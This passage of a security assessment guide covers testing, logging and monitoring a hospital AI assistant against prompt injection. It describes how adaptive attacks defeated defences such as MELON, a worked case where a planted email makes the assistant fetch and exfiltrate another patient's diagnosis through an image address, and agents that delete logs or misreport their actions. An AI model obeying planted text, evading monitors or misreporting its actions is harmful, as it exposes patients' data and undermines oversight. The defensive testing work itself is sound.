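| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers (for jailbreaks), StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% (MetaSecAlign had 2% with fixed attacks) |
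| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 76% to 95% for MELON |

Attackers can use knowledge of a defence to get around it, as with MELON. This defence runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call must have come from the retrieved text, because the second run didn't include the user's request. The attack text told any system that was summarising to ignore the planted instructions. The second run then didn't repeat the malicious call, so MELON had no match to detect, and the attack's success rate rose from 76% to 95%.

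These attackers had advantages that an outsider emailing the hospital would lack, including a lot of computing power and, when attacking detectors, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. But an outsider may be able to buy an account for the same product and practise there, and the ReLeak researchers' AI agents improved their attacks using only Copilot's responses. So it seems right to test against an attacker who knows the design. The 12 defences did not include designs such as CaMeL, in which persuasive wording helps an attacker less.

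Automated attacks cannot yet replace human testers. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and successfully attacked every model at least once. Attacks that worked against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work against weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. An assessor with little time should therefore start with attacks that have worked against more resistant models.

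### Figures for recent models

A system card is the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report the main figures from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and Digital Applied (2026) does the same for Claude Fable 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) report OpenAI's figures. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* reports December results for Google's Gemini 4 models from the security company Gray Swan, an outside tester.

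| Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | A Gray Swan benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% without safeguards, none with them | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% | Coding tasks, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | Average over OpenAI's own test environments |
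| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | OpenAI's own test, reported as 97.13% robustness |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's public tests |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan's public tests |

Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model's resistance as similar to or better than that of Opus 5 on every injection test the card reports.

The percentages for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Sol in the table come from different attacks, so the small gap between them doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon is safer. Different tests can give very different results for the same model. OpenAI's tests gave GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77%, while Anthropic's published comparison on the Gray Swan benchmark gave it 20.0% within 15 attempts, and both figures can be correct.

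A developer's models can rank differently from one test to another. Anthropic's Opus 5 had a lower attack success rate than its smaller Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark (2.0% against 5.9% within 15 attempts), but a higher one in the browser without safeguards (3.7% against 0.93%). Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was less resistant than two of them on a separate Gray Swan benchmark.

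Who runs the test also matters. Gray Swan (2026) funds its public tests itself and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, though it also evaluates models privately for AI developers. PromptArmor, a security company, advertises *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long business tasks, as the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan contradicts this claim by reporting a 2.5% attack success rate against the same model.

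Large differences between models on the same test are still informative. In Gray Swan's December results, attacks succeeded 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A hospital whose vendor uses either model should ask the vendor about it. A difference as small as 2.3% versus 2.5% shouldn't influence the choice. None of these tests included the hospital's own connectors, standing instructions or chat window.

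### What a test with no successes proves

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts on the hospital's assistant and none succeeds. The true success rate, p, could be zero, or the tester could have been unlucky. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300. This is only 0.2% if p is 2%, so a rate that high is hard to believe, but it is 22% if p is 0.5%, so 300 failures would not be surprising at that rate.

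By convention, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had a 5% probability:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

When no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. The bound is about 3% after 100 attempts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. For the browser test in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with its safeguards on, the bound is 2.3% if each of the 129 scenarios counts as one attempt.

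An upper bound of 1% may sound reassuring, but an attacker who can try 200 times at that rate succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

The clean test therefore can't rule out an attacker who would probably succeed within 200 emails.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. For example, two assistants could each have an average attack success rate of 1%. The first has a 1% chance of obeying any planted email, while the second always obeys one wording in a hundred and never obeys the others. An attacker who sends the same wording 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once against the first assistant but only a 1% chance against the second, because a wording that fails once against the second will fail every time.

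Real models fall somewhere between the two. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one success in 25 would have been virtually certain.

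The formula can therefore overstate how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. It can also understate that gain, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and may become more likely to succeed with each attempt.

A clean test result is also weaker evidence when the attacks tried were similar to one another. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated attack tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried new attacks on 40 difficult tasks. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. Forty tasks is a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers' explanation is that a tool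 keeps rewording a trick once it works, so thousands of successes may represent only a few techniques.

Suppose the 300 attempts in the hospital's test were 30 rewordings of each of ten techniques. If all versions of a technique succeed or fail together, the tester has in effect made only ten attempts, and the upper bound is 26% rather than 1%. The right bound lies somewhere between the two, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how similar the attempts were. Even then, it applies only to the kinds of attack the tester tried.

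### Marker tests

A tester also needs a reliable way to tell whether data leaked. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used as judges can be fooled too. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) avoids judges by using markers, each an invented string that the tester has put in one known place. If a marker from a forbidden record appears in the agent's answer, ordinary code can detect it, and the match shows that data leaked.

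Their benchmark, published in May 2026, has three tests:

1. A document contains an instruction to print a marker, while the user has asked only for a summary.
2. The context window contains another customer's record with a secret marker, along with an instruction to reveal it.
3. A tool result tells the agent to choose an action that its policy forbids.

Each attack has a benign control, which is the same request without the forbidden content. The control shows whether markers ever appear by chance. It also exposes a defence that blocks attacks by refusing everything, because that defence refuses the harmless request too.

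Before each run, the software also records whether the marker is still in the text the model will receive. If the defence has removed it, Alpay and Alpay call the channel closed. This record distinguishes a model that never received the secret from one that received it and happened not to repeat it.

The benchmark ran 576 times, including 48 attacks against each defence. With no defence, 18 of the 48 attacks succeeded. Delimiters, which mark where untrusted text begins and ends, didn't help, as 21 attacks succeeded with them. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases let two through. A combination of defences that removed every marker and forbidden action let none through. A result of 0 out of 48 leaves an upper bound of 6% on the true success rate, but here the records show that the channel was closed, which explains the zero and makes it more convincing than the count alone.

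The rates are weak evidence of how commercial assistants would behave, because the two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, are tiny by current standards, each test had only eight versions, and nobody adapted the attacks. The difference between 18 and 21 successes is also too small to show that delimiters do harm. Exact matching misses answers that paraphrase a secret, since they don't contain the marker. But the method needs only invented data and a text search, so the hospital can use it with any product.

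### A test for the hospital assistant

With the vendor's agreement, the hospital should run the test in a separate copy of the system with invented staff and patients. The tester signs in as an invented clinic secretary and asks ordinary questions, such as whether anyone has answered a GP's letter.

Each invented patient's record contains a marker, and the mailbox and file index contain different ones, so that a leaked marker identifies its source. Giving each patient an unusual invented diagnosis as well lets a person reading the answers notice a paraphrase. The markers should look like ordinary hospital reference numbers. AgentSecBench used strings such as BETA_CANARY_0000, which a capable model could easily recognise as part of a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models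 voice suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent ones, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

The tester then plants a document at each of the nine entry points, leaving out memory if the assistant has none. These documents include an email from outside, a CV in a shared folder, a referral letter in a patient's record and a web page. The main goal is to make the assistant send a marker to a web server that the hospital controls. Another goal could be to make it give the secretary a false appointment date, which would matter even if no data leaked. The tester should count the results for the two goals separately.

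Testing the main goal with 12 attack techniques, each tried five times at every entry point, takes 540 attempts. The techniques should include requests that look like routine office procedure, since Copilot rejected a direct command but followed a request of this kind. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a method that isolates one variable at a time. Here, that means using the same 12 techniques at every entry point, so that a difference between the email and CV results is more likely to come from the entry point than from the wording.

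If none of the 540 attempts works, the overall upper bound is about 0.6%, assuming independence. But each entry point had only 60 attempts, which leaves a bound of 4.9% for email alone. The tester should also record how far each attempt got:

- whether the assistant retrieved the planted text;
- whether the model acted on it;
- whether a marker reached an outbound route;
- whether the marker arrived outside.

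Without this information, an email that the search never found looks like a successful defence. If the assistant retrieved only 20 of the 60 emails, the test provides much less evidence about how the model treats the emails it reads, and the upper bound for the retrieved emails is 14%. The last two items show whether the model didn't follow the planted instruction, or followed it and the display then removed the image.

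The tester has to watch every outbound route. Most of them end in a request to a web server, so a single test server can cover images, links, previews and background services if each has its own address. The web search tool sends its queries elsewhere, so the tester needs a record of those queries. Staff could also pass data on by sending replies the assistant drafted, so someone checks the drafts for other patients' markers. The vendor can search its logs and error reports for the same markers. Because ZombieAgent sent data out one character at a time, the tester should look for fragments and encoded versions of each marker as well as the whole string.

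After each attempt, the tester starts a new conversation, deletes the planted document and clears any memory. Otherwise, an instruction left over from one attempt could cause a later one to succeed.

This fixed set is the cheaper half of the test. In the other half, skilled testers who know how the defences work spend an agreed period, perhaps ten working days, trying to defeat them with automated tools and their own ideas. They revise each attempt based on the result of the last. Because their attempts are not a representative sample, a percentage would mean little. It is more useful to report whether they succeeded, how long it took, what they knew and, if they failed, which limit finally stopped them.

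The hospital also needs to know how much its defences interfere with ordinary work. It could collect 200 real questions from a trial, replace the names and agree on the right answers in advance. The assistant then answers all 200 with the defences on and again with them off. If it gets 184 right without them and 170 with them, the defences have reduced the number of right answers by 14, or 7 percentage points. The set should include emails that make legitimate requests, such as a GP asking the clinic to send a form, because a filter may misclassify these as attacks.

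Testers should also ask some of the questions with a planted instruction present, because a filter that discards a suspicious email also discards the information in it. In the experiment that Help Net Security describes, the detector PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks of one type than the researchers' own method did, but the agent using it finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. An outsider could exploit such a filter to make the assistant useless without stealing anything.

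### What a test report has to state

Suppose a vendor tells the hospital that its assistant blocks 99% of prompt injection attacks. If one attack in 100 succeeded, the upper bound on the true rate is 4.7%. If 100 in 10,000 succeeded, it is 1.2%. The percentage is the same in both cases, so the hospital needs the counts to tell them apart. For the result to be usable as evidence, the report has to state:

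- the date, the versions of the product and the model, and the settings;
- whether the test covered the model alone or the whole product, and which safeguards were on;
- which tools the agent had, what data it could read and where the tester planted instructions;
- the attacker's goal, and how the tester decided whether an attempt had succeeded;
- the number of attempts and successes for each goal and entry point, and how many attempts the attacker had at each scenario;
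- how many planted texts reached the model;
- how many different techniques the attempts represent and where they came from;
- whether the attackers knew the defences and could adapt to them, and how long they had;
- how well the agent did its ordinary work under the same settings;
- who ran the test and who paid for it.

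## Logging: what must be recorded to reconstruct a disclosure

An attack can still succeed after a clean test result, and the hospital would then have to work out what happened. Suppose a local newspaper learns the diagnosis of Mr Marsh, a town councillor, and the hospital suspects the assistant. An investigator would ask which records the assistant read, for which user, what text prompted it to read them, what information left the hospital and where it went.

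An audit trail is the set of linked records from which a reviewer can answer these questions. The questions determine its contents:

- To learn which records the assistant read, the investigator needs the identifier of every item that a connector returned, and the permission decision for each call.
- To learn who it was acting for, they need the user's identity, the agent's own identity and a session number that ties the entries together.
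- To learn what prompted the reading, they need the user's request, each tool call with its arguments, the origin of each retrieved item, and the versions of the model and the configuration.
- To learn what left and where it went, they need the complete output and every outbound request.

### One planted email, entry by entry

The clinic secretary asked about Mrs Hale's appointment that morning, after an outsider had sent the clinic an email containing planted instructions. A complete log might look like this.

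| Entry | Time | Event | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Session starts | User U-212 (clinic secretary), agent A-01, delegated identity, model version 5.2, configuration 37 |
| 2 | 09:14:03 | Request | "Did we answer the GP's letter about moving Mrs Hale's appointment?" |
| 3 | 09:14:05 | Mailbox search | Arguments: "Hale appointment". Allowed. Returned messages M-801 to M-804. M-803 came from outside, from a new sender |
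| 4 | 09:14:08 | Patient record query | Arguments: Hale, next appointment. Allowed. Returned R-2290 |
| 5 | 09:14:11 | Patient record query | Arguments: Marsh, diagnosis. Allowed. Returned R-3116 |
| 6 | 09:14:15 | Answer | Two sentences about Mrs Hale, and an image whose address contains Mr Marsh's diagnosis |
| 7 | 09:14:16 | Outbound request | The secretary's browser requested an image from the server 203.0.113.7. Completed |

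Entry 5 is unusual because it is a query for Mr Marsh, whom the secretary never mentioned. Of the items in the context window then, only the email M-803 contains his name. This is strong evidence that the email prompted the query, but it isn't proof, because the harness can record what was in the context window but not which part influenced the model. The investigator could rerun the session in a test copy, several times with M-803 and several times without it. If the query appears only when the email is present, the email almost certainly prompted it.

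Entry 6 has to contain the raw answer, including the formatting code, because the secretary may have seen only two sentences and a blank space.

The hospital has to get entry 7 from its web proxy, the server through which staff computers reach the internet, because the browser made the request and the harness had no record of it. On an encrypted connection, a proxy's log usually shows which server the browser contacted but not the rest of the address. The investigator therefore takes the destination from entry 7 and the stolen data from entry 6, and can match them only if the two systems' clocks agree. If a trusted service such as Bing had fetched the image, entry 7 would show only that service.

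Each field answers something that the others don't.

| Missing field | What the investigator could not establish |
|---|---|
| User identity | Whose permissions the attack used, and whose other sessions to check |
| Agent identity | Whether the assistant opened Mr Marsh's record or the secretary did so by hand |
| Session number | Which of the morning's requests, calls and answers belong together |
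| Model and configuration version | How to rerun the session, and whether the same set-up is still in use |
| Request | Whether the secretary had asked about Mr Marsh |
| Tool calls and arguments | Whether the assistant looked for Mr Marsh by name or came across the record in a broad search |
| Item identifiers | Which email to examine, and which patients to notify |
| Item origin | That M-803 came from outside the hospital |
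| Permission decision | Whether the access check failed or correctly allowed the query |
| Output | What the image address contained |
| Outbound request | Whether the data left, or the browser blocked the image |

The log must take each item's origin from the connector that fetched it. An attacker can write "internal memo" at the top of an email, and software that looks for such words will treat the email as internal. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study in which one planted line defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the tool call that produced it prevented this.

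### Why a file-access log falls short

The hospital's record system keeps an access log. For this session, it would show that user U-212 read R-2290 and then R-3116 three seconds later. Both entries are accurate, and the secretary had permission to open both records. If the connector used a service account, the log would not even identify the secretary. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that an attacker who misuses a trusted agent leaves audit logs that look legitimate, which delays detection.

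An agent's own audit log can be much more informative. Microsoft lists the main fields of its audit records for Copilot. For each file or email, they include an identifier, the sensitivity label, whether the access succeeded, any policy that blocked it, and whether the software detected planted instructions. They also include the agent and model versions. The listed fields contain only message numbers for prompts and answers, so an investigator has to find the text elsewhere. No listed field records the destination of an image request, although one shows whether Copilot searched the web.

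A vendor's description of its log also needs checking. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reported in August 2025 that the Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log had been missing some records of file access. Microsoft classified the fault as "important" and fixed it but, according to heise online's *AI assistant*, assigned no public vulnerability number and did not plan to inform customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the repaired version and found the file details in the record. Customers still could not restore the entries missing from earlier months.

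The assessor can test the logs with a rehearsal. One person carries out a planted-email attack in the test copy of the system. A colleague who knows nothing about the attack receives only the logs and a complaint that Mr Marsh's diagnosis has leaked, and has a day to answer the investigator's questions. The assessor then compares the answers with what happened. The rehearsal tests the vendor's log, the proxy log and the hospital's ability to join them, and shows which needs work.

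### Content, references or hashes

A full log copies protected data. The log above contains Mr Marsh's diagnosis in entry 6, and it would contain both patients' records if it stored everything the connectors returned. After a few months, such a log could be among the most sensitive collections of data in the hospital.

One alternative is to store references, such as "R-3116, version 12", and leave the data where it is. This works well for patient records if the record system keeps old versions, but badly for text that an outsider controls. The secretary may delete the email, and the owner of a web page can change it an hour after the attack. The reference would then lead to nothing or to a harmless page.

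Another option is to log a hash, a short code that software computes from a text. Changing a single character changes the code, so a hash can show whether the email now in the mailbox is the one the model read, but it can't recover a deleted email. A plain hash also protects short values poorly, because anyone with a list of 10,000 diagnoses can hash them all in moments and see which one matches. A keyed hash prevents this by including a secret key in the calculation.

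Shah and Kathrotia combine the methods. Their records contain identifiers, labels and hashes, while the full text that reviewers need goes into a separate store with encryption or strict access control. It would make sense for the hospital to keep references and hashes for its own files and patient records, and full copies of text from outside, the assistant's answers, and the arguments of its tool calls. An investigator could not reliably get those last three anywhere else.

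Only a few named people should be able to open the full copies, and the hospital should log their access. The assistant's file index must exclude these copies. Otherwise, a user could ask the assistant what other people had asked it, and planted instructions in an old session's log could enter a new session.

Detailed logs can also have legal consequences. Office 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's point that if the log shows an assistant consulted a file, even briefly, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file. To answer the earlier question about Mrs Hale, the assistant read ten passages, most of them irrelevant. Leaving the file names out of the log would protect the hospital from some requests, but it would also make the log useless for finding out what an attacker had reached. It is better to keep the names and agree with the lawyers on a fixed date for deleting entries.

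### How much the log will hold

Suppose each of the 400 users gives the assistant ten tasks a day, each task takes eight tool calls, and the log stores 24 KB (about 4,000 words) per call.

400 × 10 × 8 × 24 KB = 768,000 KB, or about 770 MB a day

That makes 280 GB a year, which would fit on a laptop. Storing references and hashes takes far less space. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so 32,000 calls would produce about 17 MB a day.

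Some developers save the whole context window after every call, which makes these figures considerably larger. If each call adds 24 KB to the window, the log stores 24 KB after the first call, 48 KB after the second and 192 KB after the eighth. Over one task this adds up to 864 KB, compared with 192 KB if the log stores each result once. The daily total rises to almost 3.5 GB, most of it repetition. Every extra copy also contains protected data that somebody will later have to find and delete.

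The time needed to read a log is a bigger constraint than the cost of storing it. At ten seconds per call, one person would need 89 hours to read a single day's log of 32,000 calls. ASD's ACSC notes that agent logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it harder to extract useful information. The hospital therefore needs separate, consistently named fields that software can search. A log that stores each session as one long text may contain all the necessary information and still be too slow to use.

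### Keeping the log trustworthy

The agent must not be able to write to its own log. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs software updates. An insider asks it to apply a security update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the evidence because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs, by isolating them, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. The hospital's assistant has no write tools, but the harness writes the log, so the assessor should check that nothing the model produces can alter or suppress an entry.

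The model's explanation of its own behaviour is a weak substitute for these entries. If the investigator asked the assistant why it had opened Mr Marsh's record, it might reply that the secretary wanted to compare two appointments. The model generates that explanation from the text in its context, some of which the attacker wrote. In EchoLeak, the planted email told Copilot not to mention the email. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so in their design the harness creates every record.

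The model's reasoning is still worth keeping, if the vendor makes it available, because it can give an investigator leads. ASD's ACSC suggests flagging cases where an agent's behaviour doesn't match its stated intentions. That comparison requires a record of the agent's behaviour from a source other than the model's own account.

People can tamper with logs too. A hash chain makes this visible by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

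hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Here H is the function that computes the hash. If an employee deletes entry 5 to hide the query for Mr Marsh, the hash in entry 6 no longer matches the entry before it. But if the employee deletes entries 5, 6 and 7, the remaining four still form a valid chain. Someone who controls the whole store can also change an entry and recompute every hash after it. Shah and Kathrotia explicitly exclude such an operator from their threat model.

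The usual remedy is to send the latest hash regularly to somebody else. The Agent Flight Recorder, which Shah and Kathrotia describe, can publish it on a public ledger. The hospital could simply have the vendor send the hash, say every ten minutes, to a server the vendor doesn't control. This is worth doing because the vendor often runs the log and would be embarrassed by some of its contents.

In Shah and Kathrotia's measurements, creating the record for an action typically took 22 millionths of a second, so logging a day's 32,000 calls would take less than a second of processing in total. But a chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. An attacker may find a route that the harness doesn't log, or flood the log with so many events that some are lost, and Shah and Kathrotia list both as open problems. The assessor can at least disconnect the log store in a test copy and see whether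 the assistant keeps reading patient records. If it does, the assessor should report that it fails open.

### Tasks that run across sessions

The example attack lasted 14 seconds, within one session. But if the assistant has memory, an email it reads in March could plant a note that affects an answer in October. The log of the October session would show only that the assistant read one of its own notes.

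To make it possible to reconstruct a disclosure, Shah and Kathrotia propose logging each point at which the harness moves content from one place to another. They identify eight such transfers, including a tool result entering the context window, a summary replacing older text, and a note going into memory. Each record lists the items that went in, the items that came out, and where each item originated.

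The test used 240 runs of several steps each. Half were harmless, and each of the others contained one of six deliberate faults, such as a planted instruction with a false claim about its source or a summary that dropped a restriction set by the user.

| What the log contained | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged by mistake | Faulty runs in which the log led to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
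| Standard traces of the agent's activity | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, with checks in code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model-based checks added | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

When the researchers removed the fields that linked each item to its sources, the last figure fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. No other group of fields made as much difference.

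The hospital should not expect to find the cause of 98.3% of its own incidents, because Shah and Kathrotia both chose the faults and designed the records to catch them. Several of the faults happen inside the harness, where a log of tool calls can't record them. Two of the six faults involve undoing earlier steps, which matters little for an assistant that changes nothing. There were no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, but the upper bound on the false alarm rate is still 2.5%, which would mean 100 false alarms a day across the hospital's 4,000 tasks. The effect of removing the source links is the more useful result. If a vendor's log lists tool calls but can't connect a memory entry to the email behind it, more storage won't fix the problem.

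Shah and Kathrotia add that the original session records must last as long as any memory entry that came from them. If the hospital deletes logs after six months, the record of the March session will be gone by October. The easiest solution is to make memory entries expire before the session logs do.

### Noticing a disclosure while it happens

Investigators can consult the log after a complaint, but software can also monitor it continuously for suspicious patterns. ASD's ACSC recommends comparing an agent's behaviour with a baseline and triggering an alert or a pause when the behaviour departs from that baseline.

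Failed calls are the simplest signal. An attacker who doesn't know what the secretary may open will probably try things that the secretary may not, so a burst of refusals in one session is worth reviewing. But if the file index removes forbidden passages before it searches, an attacker's search returns an ordinary list of results and no refusal. Only attempts to open a particular file or record will then show up as failures.

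Opening an unusual number of records is another signal. If the secretary's tasks normally involve one or two patients, a task that opens 40 records is probably the result of an attack, a badly worded question or an employee's curiosity. The baseline should be specific to the job, since someone in the records department may open 40 in a morning.

A marker record is an invented item that no legitimate task needs, such as a nonexistent patient or a file of fake passwords. In a test, markers show whether data leaked. In the live system, the assistant triggers an alert whenever it retrieves one, and an outbound request that contains a marker is close to proof of theft. The hospital should first monitor the markers in a trial, because a search by meaning will sometimes return a fake file by accident. It should also keep the invented patients out of clinic lists and statistics, for instance by adding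 them only to the view that the assistant reads.

None of these signals would have caught the theft of Mr Marsh's diagnosis, which involved only two patients, no refusals and no marker. An alert for requests to servers that nobody at the hospital had contacted before would have caught it, but a busy hospital's browsers contact new servers all day. A more precise rule would flag any image in an answer that loads from an outside server, though a hospital that can flag such images may as well block them.

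An alert would also have come too late for anyone to stop this theft, because the data left 14 seconds after the session began. Detection would mainly help the hospital stop the next theft and warn Mr Marsh before the newspaper did. An automatic pause can act sooner, but it is practical only if false alarms are rare enough for staff to tolerate. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a monitor with general-purpose rules caught most attack sequences but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps. At the hospital, that rate would interrupt 1,172 tasks a day.

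### Legal duties on logs

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 12 prescribes particular fields for only one category of system, so providers of other high-risk systems must work out which fields serve those purposes.

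Article 19 requires the provider to keep logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep the logs that it controls, so a hospital whose vendor holds all the logs should settle in the contract how it will get access to them. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the retention period.

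These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. An assistant that finds letters may well not be high-risk. That could change if staff began to use it to decide which patients to see first, so the hospital should record how it reached its classification and which use it has approved.

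*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls won't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from poor delegation or oversight. Article 12 doesn't explicitly mention records of delegation or oversight, so regulators may not agree. Whatever they decide, the hospital's log ends when the answer appears, so it can't show whether the secretary then pasted the answer into a letter.

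In the United States, eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* already requires the organisations it covers to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing or using electronic health information. A hospital that stores logs but never examines them has therefore done only half of what the rule requires. The health department's newsletter, HHS (2017), explains that audit trails cover activity by application processes as well as by users, which is a good reason to log the agent under its own identity. The audit-control provision lists no fields and sets no retention period. The department plans to amend the wider security rule, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, reports that the department has moved the expected date for the final version from May 2026 to July 2027.

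A product's standard retention period may be shorter than the law requires. Microsoft keeps audit records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, but six calendar months last 181 to 184 days. A hospital that must keep these records for six months would need to export them before the 180 days end.

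## Review criteria that apply to any vendor, and what counts as evidence

Suppose three suppliers offer the hospital a correspondence assistant. One says its product "respects existing permissions", another says its product "blocks prompt injection", and the third says "the sandbox has no network access". The hospital can't compare these statements, and an assessor can't tell from any of them what observation would prove it false.

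A vendor-neutral criterion specifies a property of the system, a test for it and the result that counts as a pass. It doesn't name products or features, so any vendor can answer it. The *Preface* to a draft of OWASP's AI security standard uses much the same rule, allowing only requirements that someone can check objectively by testing, inspection or audit.

A vendor-neutral question can still fail to produce adequate evidence. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* has seven yes-or-no questions, including whether the organisation has tested how its agent handles prompt injection. A team that tried three planted emails and saw all three attacks succeed could truthfully answer yes. Google reasonably offers the questions as a way to start conversations, but the hospital couldn't base an approval on the answers.

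### Three vendor statements rewritten as criteria

| Vendor's statement | Property | Test | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Respects existing permissions" | Every kind of search returns only items that the user could open directly | Four accounts with different access each look for all four accounts' private phrases, using every kind of search. The assessor then withdraws one permission | Only the 4 permitted combinations out of 16 succeed, the connectors return nothing forbidden, and the withdrawn file disappears within 24 hours |
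| "Blocks prompt injection" | No answer can send data to an outside server, whatever the model writes | Feed the chat window prepared answers that contain images and links in every notation it accepts | No request reaches the test server, and no outside link is clickable |
| "The sandbox has no network access" | A program in the sandbox can't contact anything outside it | Run programs that try to connect by site name and by numeric address, before and after deleting the network settings | No connection or name lookup reaches the test server |

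A vendor who says "respects existing permissions" may mean only that the connector signs in as the user. Developers have to add permission checks to searches separately, and they may add them to one kind of search but forget another. FINOS, a foundation for open-source work in finance, calls for access control on every query path, including searches by meaning and filtered searches. For filtered searches, FINOS specifies in another document that "the service MUST verify the requester is authorized to access that field". Suppose the secretary can filter the file index by patient and department. If a filter for Marsh and oncology returns "1 result, access denied", the secretary learns that Mr Marsh has an oncology file without opening it.

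The second criterion concerns the display because no test can show that a model will resist every future wording of an attack. The hospital can add a separate criterion for the model that sets a maximum number of successful attacks in a specified test. It should set that maximum before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose whatever number the preferred vendor achieved.

ReLeak describes an escape from a sandbox about which Microsoft had made the third promise in its documentation, so the test includes deleting the network settings. Name lookups matter because a computer requests a site's numeric address before connecting to it, and that request can reach a server run by the site's owner. A program could disclose a diagnosis by putting it in the name, without connecting to the site. For the hospital's own assistant, which runs no code, the entry would be "not applicable".

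The hospital chose the 24-hour limit in the first row. A bank might insist on one hour, but each customer should apply the same limit to all its vendors.

### OWASP's verification standard

The hospital can take some of its criteria from a published standard. OWASP, an open community that publishes free security guidance, has released version 1.0 of its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS). The standard contains 191 requirements in twelve chapters, on subjects from training data to logging, and assigns each requirement to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system. Level 2 is for systems such as those that process personal data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure and regulated industries.

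The hospital's assistant processes personal data, which points to level 2, but a hospital is also a regulated organisation and arguably critical infrastructure, which could justify level 3. OWASP leaves the choice to each organisation. Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, recommends level 2 as the default for production systems and level 3 where the business impact, regulation or likely attackers justify it. A sensible compromise would be to meet level 2 throughout and add the level 3 requirements for controls that stand between an outsider's email and the patient records.

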